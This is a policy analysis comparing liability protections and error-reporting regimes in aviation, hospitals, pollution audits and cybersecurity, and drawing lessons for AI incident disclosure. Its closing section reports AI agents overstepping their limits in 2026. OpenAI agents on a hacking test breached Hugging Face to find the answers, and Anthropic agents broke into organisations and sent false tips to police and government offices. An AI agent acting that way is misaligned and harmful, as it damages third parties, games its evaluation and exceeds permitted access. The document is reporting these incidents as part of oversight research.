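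Congress settled the matter in 1996 with an exemption for lenders. A lender is no longer liable just because it has the power to influence a borrower; it must actually take control of the borrower's environmental compliance or daily operations. A lender may inspect the property, give financial advice, and require a cleanup without losing the exemption. It may also take over the property after a default if it tries to sell within a reasonable time.

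Superfund pays for cleanups rather than compensating people who become ill, so the exemption left neighbors free to sue for personal injury under state law. The cost fell on others liable for the same site, who had one fewer company to split the bill with, and on the government where nobody else could pay. The special taxes that had financed these cleanups expired at the end of 1995, so ordinary taxpayers bore more of this cost over time. Neighbors could also suffer if a lack of money delayed a cleanup.

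### Who would leave first in AI

In both episodes, the companies that withdrew earned little from the risky activity and could pay large damages. The implant makers and the owners of polluting factories stayed because they had no other business. A university that tests AI models is in a similar position to DuPont. Suppose it receives $50,000 for a three-month study of an unreleased model, and its lawyers see a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $2 million to defend. The expected legal cost is $100,000, twice the fee, even if the university is certain to win.

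Unlike DuPont, an organization such as METR has no larger business to return to, because its main purpose is testing models. It also has too little money to attract many lawsuits. But it could hardly survive legal bills like DuPont's, so it might insist that the developer cover them. This should be easier to arrange than it was with implants, because a large AI company is far better able to keep such a promise than Vitek was. The evaluator would then need both access and legal protection from the company it was supposed to judge.

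Small companies that adapt a developer's model for hospitals or schools are more like Vitek. They take the most direct risks and may be unable to pay for a serious accident. The developer is then the wealthy supplier, and losing a small customer would barely reduce its revenue. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might stop serving start-ups. Companies that rent out computing power could also withdraw. Start-ups would then suffer more than frontier developers, even if the law were aimed at the frontier developers.

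A frontier developer would lose much more by giving up its own models than these suppliers and lenders lost by withdrawing. The experience of the medical-device companies suggests that it might delay new products during a lawsuit but would continue its research. But like the banks, it could keep its main business and drop partners that earn it little.

The *Fleet Factors* ruling is most relevant to evaluators with real influence. If an AI law held anyone who could have prevented a release liable, an evaluator would be safer giving advice that the developer could ignore than having the power to delay a dangerous model. Legislators could avoid this by copying the 1996 exemption and listing what evaluators may do, such as testing a model, warning the developer, and insisting on a fix. Victims would lose little from this exemption as long as the developer could pay them, but if a disaster bankrupted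 the developer, they might have nobody else to sue, like the patients who received Vitek's implants.

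## Aviation, hospitals and pollution audits: protecting those who report errors

Congress protected implant suppliers and lenders by barring claims against them. Rules that protect people who report errors are usually narrower and still leave victims someone to sue. American pilots report mistakes to NASA, hospitals report them to patients and outside safety organizations, and factories report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each group fears different consequences, so a protection that works for one may be useless to another.

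| Who reports to whom | What the reporter fears | Main protection | Whom victims can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot to NASA | Fine or suspended license | No penalty for inadvertent violations, and no names | The airline |
| Hospital or doctor to patient | Damages | In most states, a ban on using the apology as evidence | The hospital or doctor |
| Hospital to safety organization | Damages | Legal privilege for the report | The hospital |
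| Factory to EPA | Fine | A smaller fine | The factory |

### How a pilot's report travels

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

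The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules, began inviting reports of hazards in 1975. Within months it asked NASA to collect the reports instead, because it expected more people to report to an agency that had no enforcement powers and kept their names secret. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, without hurting anyone. She files a report online with NASA, putting her name on a section called the identification strip. Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days, and one may call her for details. If a confusing chart caused the mistake, NASA can send an alert, without her name, to the office that publishes the chart. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, returns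 the strip as proof that she filed, and destroys the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but its *ASRS Program Briefing* gives examples of alerts that worked. After an alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

The pilot has two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use her report to punish her, and NASA won't hand it over. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached. Second, if the FAA learns of the climb some other way, such as from radar, it can record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

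- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The word "inadvertently" also excludes some violations that aren't deliberate. In a 1982 case, a federal appeals court said that someone who knocks over a cup of coffee by turning suddenly acts inadvertently, while someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice. Shackelford, an aviation law firm, describes a later case in which a pilot lost the waiver although his conduct wasn't deliberate.

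NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, 8,841 a month in 2023, and generally more than 10,000 a month by April 2026. By then it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

Many pilots probably file mainly to protect their licenses, since a report takes only a few minutes. NASA encourages this with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" But the system has handled defensive reporting better than banking has, because specialists read every report, combine those about the same event, and choose which to analyze fully. We can't tell how many reports NASA would receive without the waiver, because pilots have had it since the system began.

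### Airlines pay, but pilots report

Airlines face something close to strict liability for international flights. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, an airline must compensate a passenger injured or killed in an accident even if the airline was careful. This rule covers the first 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account) of damages, or about $202,500, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). Damages have no upper limit, as IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, notes, but an airline can avoid paying the amount above the threshold by showing that it was not negligent, according to the law firm Deneys. If a passenger's death causes a loss of $1 million and the airline proves that it was careful, it owes about $202,500.

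Strict liability and extensive reporting therefore exist in the same industry, but this proves little about whether strictly liable companies will report their own errors. Pilots decide whether to file their reports, but airlines pay the damages. The reports also usually concern events that injured nobody, so there is no claim for them to support. And the treaty doesn't cover domestic American flights, where passengers generally have to prove negligence.

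The example does show that employees of a strictly liable company can report freely to an outsider if the company can't stop them and the outsider removes their names.

The FAA's separate program for airlines and other companies is a closer comparison. A company can avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation and adopts a lasting fix (FAA, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, 2024). The FAA cannot waive damages, however, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' lawyers can obtain the safety reports that employees file with their own airlines. Airlines have kept their internal reporting programs despite this uncertainty, but they have unusually strong reasons to prevent crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten away customers.

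### Warnings that the FAA did not use

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport since October 2021. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time (FlightGlobal, 2025).

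The FAA had neither analyzed the data sufficiently nor acted on warnings from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, also listed problems with the FAA's safety culture. A witness at an NTSB hearing said FAA staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because reports made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. A promise not to fine people who report errors doesn't protect them from retaliation by their own managers.

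Some of the hazards remained almost two years after the crash, according to *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026). The FAA had plenty of reports, so stronger legal protection for people who report hazards would probably not have prevented the collision. The agency needed people with the time and authority to act on those reports.

### Telling patients the truth in Michigan

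Hospitals have more to lose than pilots from reporting an error, because they may have to pay damages for it. American medical malpractice law is based on negligence, so a patient has to prove that the treatment was careless, and a hospital that admits an error may supply that proof.

Disclosure may also tell patients about errors they would never have discovered. Suppose a hospital's errors injure 100 patients a year, and ten of them find out and sue, at a cost of $400,000 each. The hospital pays $4 million. If it told all 100 and paid them $75,000 each, it would pay $7.5 million. An earlier modeling study concluded that disclosure might well raise hospitals' costs for this reason.

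The University of Michigan Health System tried disclosure anyway. Before 2001, it usually gave malpractice claims to its defense lawyers. In July 2001, it began to investigate each claim, admit fault when it found an error, and offer compensation. When it found no error, it explained why and fought the claim. By 2003, it was also using staff reports to identify injured patients. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the periods before and after the change.

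| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Liability costs fell by about 59% relative to the system's revenue. But the study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during much of the period. The state had also restricted malpractice suits in 1994, which may have reduced claims for years afterward. The health system forecast considerably higher costs without a disclosure program, but several of its employees helped write the study. The study is good evidence that a hospital can disclose errors without a surge in costs, but weak evidence that disclosure caused the savings.

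The fall in paid claims complicates the case for the program, because a hospital that tells more patients about its errors should, if anything, compensate more of them. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that staff may not have disclosed every error. They also suggest that care may have become safer, that honest explanations may have satisfied some patients, or that the hospital may have stopped paying to settle weak claims. Without knowing which explanation is right, we can't tell how much of the saving came at the expense of injured patients.

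Staff reported many more incidents internally, even though the hospital might tell patients what the reports revealed. The yearly number rose from 2,660 just before the program to 15,650 in fiscal year 2008. It had already risen from 360 in 1998, so the program can't explain the whole increase, but disclosure to patients clearly didn't stop staff from reporting. Michigan made reporting easier for staff by usually settling claims in its own name, so it rarely had to report individual doctors to the national database of malpractice payments.

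Later studies are somewhat less encouraging about savings. A study of digestive-disease patients at Michigan found 38 claims before the program and 28 afterward (summarized in Medical Economics). Because the later period had far more patient visits, the rate fell more sharply, from about 16 claims per 100,000 visits to about 7. But the patients all came from the same health system, so the study doesn't show whether other hospitals could do as well.

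In the best test, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), Kachalia and other researchers compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had such a program with similar hospitals that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better at some of the four, but most other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse. An earlier study of the same program found that 91% of its cases didn't qualify for compensation, and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. Most bad outcomes evidently don't come from errors that a hospital has to pay for, which is one reason disclosure costs less than hospitals fear.

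Mayer's *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation* reports that the hospital group MedStar introduced a similar program in ten hospitals in 2014, but that such programs were still rare in 2017. Michigan's approach was probably easier to adopt there because its health system insured itself and employed nearly all its doctors. Elsewhere, a hospital may want to admit an error while an independent surgeon and her insurer want to deny it.

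### Apologies and privileged reports

Apology laws, a much simpler protection, stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed them. Legislators expected doctors to apologize more and patients to sue less.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with eight years of an insurer's records on about 90% of the American doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on claims or payments. Among the others, claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits, and payments more than doubled (figures from Newswise). A patient with a sponge left inside her already knows that something went wrong, but one whose doctor overlooked a symptom may learn of the mistake only from the apology. She can't use the apology in court,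 but she now knows to look for other evidence.

Only about 4% of the roughly 9,000 doctors faced a claim, so the results depend on a few hundred cases in one specialty. An earlier study by Ho and Liu found that payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But Ho and Liu used a national database that includes only cases in which someone paid, so both findings may be right. Suppose apologies lead to five new claims of $100,000 each, on top of ten existing claims of $250,000. The average payment falls from $250,000 to $200,000, but the total doctors pay rises from $2.5 million to $3 million.

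Apology laws may also fail because they protect too little. Most cover only expressions of sympathy, not explanations of what went wrong. Under these laws, a doctor can safely say "I'm sorry this happened" but may not be protected if she adds that she misread the scan.

There is some evidence that the laws made care worse. In *The Failure of "Sorry"* (2018), McMichael examined 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks and found that patients stayed longer in states with apology laws. He also found some evidence that more of them died. He thinks clumsy apologies led to more claims, and that doctors then practiced more cautiously to avoid being sued. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't observe the apologies.

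The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports that hospitals don't intend patients to see. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, which collects analyses from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Legal privilege keeps the analysis out of malpractice suits, with narrow exceptions, but doesn't cover medical records. If a nurse gives ten times the correct dose because two bottles look alike, the patient's lawyer can obtain the chart and question the nurse, but can't obtain the hospital's analysis of why the pharmacy stored the bottles together.

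In 2017, Florida's highest court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Hospitals can therefore misjudge which documents the privilege protects, and some may write less down as a result. In 2019, federal inspectors found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. There is no good estimate of how many additional reports the privilege led to, because many states already protected similar reviews.

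### Factories that turn themselves in

Many American environmental laws impose civil penalties under strict liability. A factory that releases more of a chemical than its permit allows owes a fine even if it maintained its equipment well. A company that hires engineers to look for violations may therefore be collecting evidence against itself, which is the problem Arlen described.

The EPA adopted its audit policy in 1995 to make such checks less risky for companies. EPA fines normally have two parts, one that takes away what the company saved by breaking the rule and another that reflects how serious the violation was. The policy can reduce or remove the second part. Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by not installing a filter, and the second part of its fine would be $200,000. If the factory meets all the policy's conditions, it pays only the $30,000. If it found the violation by chance rather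 than through systematic checks but meets every other condition, the second part falls by 75% to $50,000, and it pays $80,000 in total.

The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before a regulator or a plaintiff would have found it, and must normally fix it within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm. Neighbors can still sue for damages, and the EPA has no power to waive those claims.

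Many companies wanted more protection, and about half the states passed laws that offered it, beginning with Oregon in 1993. Some laws made audit reports privileged, while others gave companies immunity from state penalties for violations they disclosed and corrected. The EPA objected that privilege could hide evidence of pollution from regulators and the public. Even where a state granted immunity, the EPA could still enforce federal law.

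Companies did report their own violations under the federal policy, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, concluded that these were typically minor compared with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Many involved missing reports or records rather than pollution. Companies may have fixed serious violations quietly or avoided looking for them, and the policy itself excluded the most harmful ones. Companies willing to audit themselves may also have had few serious violations to report.

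Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Immunity also made disclosure more likely. Inspections probably encouraged disclosure by convincing managers that someone might find the violations anyway. But regulators may have been more likely to inspect facilities that had more violations to disclose, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

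Toffel and Short then asked whether companies used disclosure to win leniency while neglecting their duties. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that regulators less often inspected facilities that had disclosed violations, yet those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. This is reassuring, though companies already planning to improve may have been the most willing to disclose.

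### When protection works

The protections worked best when they removed the reporter's main fear. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so its promise not to do so is valuable. An AI engineer has no such license, but she may fear that her employer will fire her for reporting a dangerous model. Neither a waiver of government fines nor a ban on using her report in court would protect her from that.

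A company that must pay for its own errors needs a different reason to report them. Michigan and the inspected factories had less to gain from silence, because Michigan could expect many injured patients to learn the truth from their records or lawyers, and the factories could expect another visit. An AI developer whose model helped a criminal steal money may face neither risk. A reduced fine would give it little reason to report unless inspectors could examine its records, and it would still face the victim's claim for damages.

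Keeping a report out of court does little to protect the reporter if victims learn from the report that they have a claim, as they do from apologies. NASA avoids this problem by removing names, which does victims little harm because most of its reports concern near misses. Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing chart, but only a few companies train frontier models, and their engineers could often guess which one a report was about. An AI reporting system might have to publish general lessons and keep the details secret, which would make the reports less useful to other developers.

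There is little evidence from aviation or pollution control that protecting people who report errors makes them careless, but the protections there were limited. Pilots lose the penalty waiver if they act deliberately or have a recent violation, and factories must still fix the problems they report. The University of Michigan's health system kept compensating patients for its errors. None of these cases shows what would happen if companies could escape damages by reporting. They suggest that an AI law could waive fines for prompt reports without removing victims' claims, but they give little reason to expect developers to volunteer their most expensive mistakes.

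*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from errors and punishing them, because people who expect punishment stay silent. For AI, it may help to have one body collect confidential reports of near misses while a regulator receives mandatory reports of serious harm. The confidential body would still need enough staff to read its reports and someone with the power to act on them.

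## Cybersecurity: breach reports and threat sharing

Cybersecurity is the comparison field closest to AI in its technology and workforce. After a break-in, a company can give others technical traces of the attacker, such as the internet address the attack came from. It can also explain why its defenses failed, but that explanation may help people who sue it. A 2015 American law protects companies that share the traces but gives little protection for the explanation, and many hacked companies no longer write one down.

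### How lawyers run a breach investigation

Suppose hackers steal patient records from a chain of clinics. The emergency number on the clinics' insurance policy reaches a law firm, not the insurer. The law firm hires forensic investigators to trace the break-in, under a contract the clinics also sign. The investigators discover that an administrator had a weak password and no second login check, and tell the lawyer by phone. The lawyer briefs the clinics' managers, and nobody writes a report.

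Lawyers do this to keep the findings out of court. Legal privilege can cover consultants who help a lawyer give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither reliably covers a technical report that the company would have wanted anyway. The clinics need to know how the hackers got in whether or not anyone sues, so a judge may treat their report as an ordinary business document.

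In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its breach report. In January 2021 another court made a hacked law firm give its report to a former client whose confidential information had become public, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the hacked firm had commissioned the report through its lawyers but had also used it for business purposes. Sharing even a summary can be risky, since a 2023 ruling cited in Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* found that a company lost protection for its full report by disclosing a shorter one. By 2025 Greenberg Traurig's lawyers were advising companies to assume that privilege would not cover their communications with forensic investigators (Dissent, *Privilege Under Pressure*, 2025).

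### What the investigators and lawyers said

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence on how this affects investigations. It draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% produced none afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

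Several lawyers said they would probably not request a written report if the company's security had been very poor or if a lawsuit was likely. They were more willing if the company had good defenses or nobody had been hurt. Anyone who studied only the written reports would therefore get too favorable a picture of how companies fail.

Lawyers also tried to keep recommendations out of the reports that investigators did write. One worried that a client would receive nine recommendations, carry out three, and then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Giving the advice aloud instead works poorly. An investigator said nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needs to block. Employees who heard the advice may leave, and technical staff have no written recommendations to show managers when they ask for money to fix the problem.

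Insurers almost never received written findings about breaches, although they could have used them to learn which defenses work and to advise other customers. They rarely insisted on getting them, partly because they also pay if the hacked company loses a lawsuit, so an incriminating report could cost them money. Some also feared losing customers. But when one foreign insurer refused to pay a claim without the report, the company handed it over.

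Government agencies had mixed success getting information from companies. A state insurance regulator usually could, because it could threaten to revoke a company's license. Many lawyers thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, because they believed it either had too few staff to bring a case or was as harsh on companies that cooperated as on those that didn't. Similarly, factories in the pollution audits disclosed more after an inspection.

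Companies behaved differently before a breach. Privilege rarely covers routine security tests, but most interviewees thought its absence did little to discourage testing, because finding a weakness early is so valuable. One lawyer added that a test is unlikely to identify the weakness that leads to a later breach. Lawyers still softened some of the results, and one told investigators to leave a terrible assessment in draft form.

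This suggests that AI developers would keep testing their models even if plaintiffs could obtain the results, but might avoid writing honest accounts of accidents. The comparison may be too optimistic about testing, though, because a developer that tests whether its model can hack into banks is looking for the danger that victims might later sue over.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. They also didn't interview senior in-house lawyers at hacked companies, who might have described overruling outside advice. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and lawyers had little reason to exaggerate a practice that reflects badly on them.

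### Silence without strict liability

American breach victims mostly sue for negligence or breach of contract, not under strict liability. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he didn't want recommendations in writing because a plaintiff could argue that the company was negligent for ignoring its own expert. Rejecting strict liability for AI would not remove this fear. Adopting it might reduce the fear somewhat, because proof of carelessness would matter less.

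The legal risk may also be smaller than feared. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach discovery. Suppose a written report would save the clinics $40,000 by preventing future break-ins, and would be worth another $200,000 to other companies if the clinics shared it. If there is a 2% chance that a plaintiff will obtain the report and use it to add $3 million to a settlement, its expected legal cost is $60,000. That is more than the clinics would save, so they do without it. If the true chance is only 1%, the expected cost is $30,000 and the report is worth having, but the clinics would need to disregard their lawyer's advice.

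Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms overstate the danger of written reports because their control over investigations depends on it. The firms most opposed to written reports specialized in breaches and received most of their cases through insurers. Those cases were typically small and unlikely to lead to expensive lawsuits. If lawyers' business interests help keep companies silent, reducing liability may not change their advice quickly.

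### A privilege combined with disclosure

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege for the response to a breach. It would apply whether or not the company hired a lawyer, and would cover discussions among its own technical staff. The company could share a report with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues would not extend it to security work done before a breach, because they found little evidence that fear of lawsuits was distorting that work, and because victims need information about it to show that a company was careless. They also suggest a rule against using repairs made after a breach as evidence that the earlier defenses were inadequate.

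On its own, this privilege would deprive victims of the best explanation of what went wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues would also require hacked companies to disclose standard facts about serious breaches. A more ambitious version of their proposal would use automated tools to preserve server logs and other raw evidence, which victims' lawyers could obtain. In the clinics' case, a patient would see the records showing that the administrator's account had no second login check, but not the investigators' report.

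The payment card industry separates the two tasks to some extent. Its rules require a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with the industry's standards council. After hackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, the company also ran a separate investigation for its lawyers. Target accepted that customers suing it could obtain the card investigation, and a court let it keep the lawyers' investigation private. None of the lawyers interviewed ran two investigations just to protect privilege, mainly because of the cost. Automated evidence collection might be cheaper, but there is no evidence yet on how well the full proposal would work.

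### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat indicators and defensive measures with the federal government or with one another. An indicator might be the address of a malicious website or the method hackers used to get past a login page. A defensive measure might be a filter that blocks such threats.

Companies can't be sued for sharing this information if they follow the Act's conditions, and they are also protected from antitrust claims. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use it in proceedings against the company. Sharing it with the government doesn't waive any existing legal privilege.

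To qualify for protection from lawsuits, a company must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, remove personal information unrelated to the threat, and follow certain security rules. If it shares with the government, it generally must also use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

The clinics could therefore warn other companies about the hackers' internet address without fear of being sued over the warning. But their patients could still sue over the stolen records, and the Act wouldn't stop them from demanding the information that the clinics had shared. The Act thus takes very little away from victims, but gives hacked companies little help with the lawsuits they fear most. It also does nothing to encourage a company to investigate a breach properly, as Schwarcz and colleagues point out, because a company can share an internet address without finding out why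 its defenses failed.

### Participation rose, then collapsed

In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), opened a free system called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants' computers exchange threat indicators so that when one participant is attacked, the others can quickly block the attacker. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

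| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general mainly blamed the agency for not doing enough to recruit and keep them. In 2022, one federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, which The Record attributed to security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended heavily on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one.

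The Act's protections were in force throughout these years, so they can't explain why participation rose and then fell. The protections may have been necessary for companies to join, but they weren't enough to keep companies participating.

These numbers are also weak evidence of how useful the sharing was. The DHS Office of Inspector General's earlier report, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), found that few participants contributed indicators and that the information often lacked the context needed to act on it. Knowing that an address is malicious is less useful without knowing whom the attackers are targeting and how. The inspector general later asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those it interviewed called the system useful, but they may have been the most satisfied participants.

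The automated system also covers only part of the sharing that the Act protects. Companies also exchange warnings through industry groups, email and personal contacts. CNAS says the Act has "demonstrably strengthened" American cyber defenses by giving companies the confidence to share. GAO found that companies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act, which led to the automated tools. This suggests the Act helped, but the new tools may have contributed as much as the legal protection. No good count of all sharing before and after 2015 exists that would separate the two effects.

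### When the protections lapsed

Congress let the Act's protections lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites the cybersecurity agency's guidance. Congress then extended them through September 2026, and another temporary measure moved the deadline to December 11.

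By late November 2026, Congress had still not agreed on a long-term renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long-term renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Other senators have proposed a ten-year extension without that provision, and the House included an extension through 2035 in its defense bill. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups urged Congress in November to keep the House's extension.

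The lapses could have shown how much the legal protection mattered, but nobody seems to have published measurements of sharing during them. Before the first lapse, industry groups warned of serious consequences. The government kept its automated system running, as it had promised (Bloomberg Government, *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses*, 2025).

A year later, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). His view deserves some weight because he supports renewing the Act and had no obvious reason to play down the damage. However, his members had already chosen to share, so he was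 poorly placed to see companies that stayed away. Similarly, long-standing partnerships between American and Chinese researchers survived better than new ones after 2018.

The lapse also lasted only six weeks. Companies that expected Congress to restore the protections had little reason to end their sharing arrangements, especially since one Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively. A permanent repeal might have a much larger effect.

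The United States is also moving toward mandatory reporting. A 2022 law will require companies in critical sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the government, and will give them some protection from liability for doing so. The detailed rule was due in October 2025 but was still under White House review in November 2026, so there are no results yet.

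### Buried findings in AI

Some insurers want to avoid repeating cybersecurity's mistakes with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which would benefit from better information about losses.

An AI insurer that also covers a developer's legal costs would have the same reason as cyber insurers not to insist on a report. It would be more likely to get one if the developer could share it without giving up legal privilege, as Schwarcz and colleagues propose. The insurer would also need to keep requiring reports when a competitor offered coverage without them.

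Trout and colleagues also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, set up an anonymous database like NASA's for voluntary reports, and make it clearer who is liable. They support a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act so that AI companies can create their own center for sharing threats.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organizations what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This doesn't show that fear of liability prevents sharing. There is more direct evidence in a November 2026 GAO report, summarized by Bureaucracy Times, in which experts said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. These are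 opinions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with what lawyers said about breach reports.

AI flaws may also be harder to disclose safely than ordinary software flaws. A software company can often release a fix and then publish the details. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that fixing an AI model may require expensive retraining, and may not be possible. A developer might therefore keep offering a model after finding a flaw in it. A written report would then prove that the developer knew about the danger, and publishing the details could help attackers exploit the flaw.

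Daniel thinks the 2015 Act's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share. He still wants them updated to mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That change would help a developer warn others about an outside attacker, but wouldn't clearly help when the developer's own model causes the harm. Anthropic's agent, for example, sent the police a false tip about a murder, and that failure probably doesn't count as a cybersecurity threat. Even if Congress expanded the Act to cover such failures, the Act would protect the developer only from claims over the warning, and anyone the agent had harmed could still sue.

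## AI incidents: what companies disclosed in 2026 and under what pressure

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organizations' computers and sent false information to government offices. Legal pressure on the two companies grew from month to month as they decided whom to tell. They usually disclosed serious break-ins within days of finding them, but they found some of them months after they happened. OpenAI did not disclose one incident until reporters exposed it.

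| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in at one organization | January | August | September |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organizations | April onward | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI: takeover of a German wiki | May onward | Weeks before September 4, or earlier | September 4 |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | July | July 19–20 | July 21 |
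| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 9 |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI agents taking a hacking test breached Hugging Face while looking for the answers. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its staff connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and the company told both Hugging Face and the public on July 21, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

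One day is fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. The victim had already gone to the police and was examining its records, so somebody would probably have identified the agents anyway.

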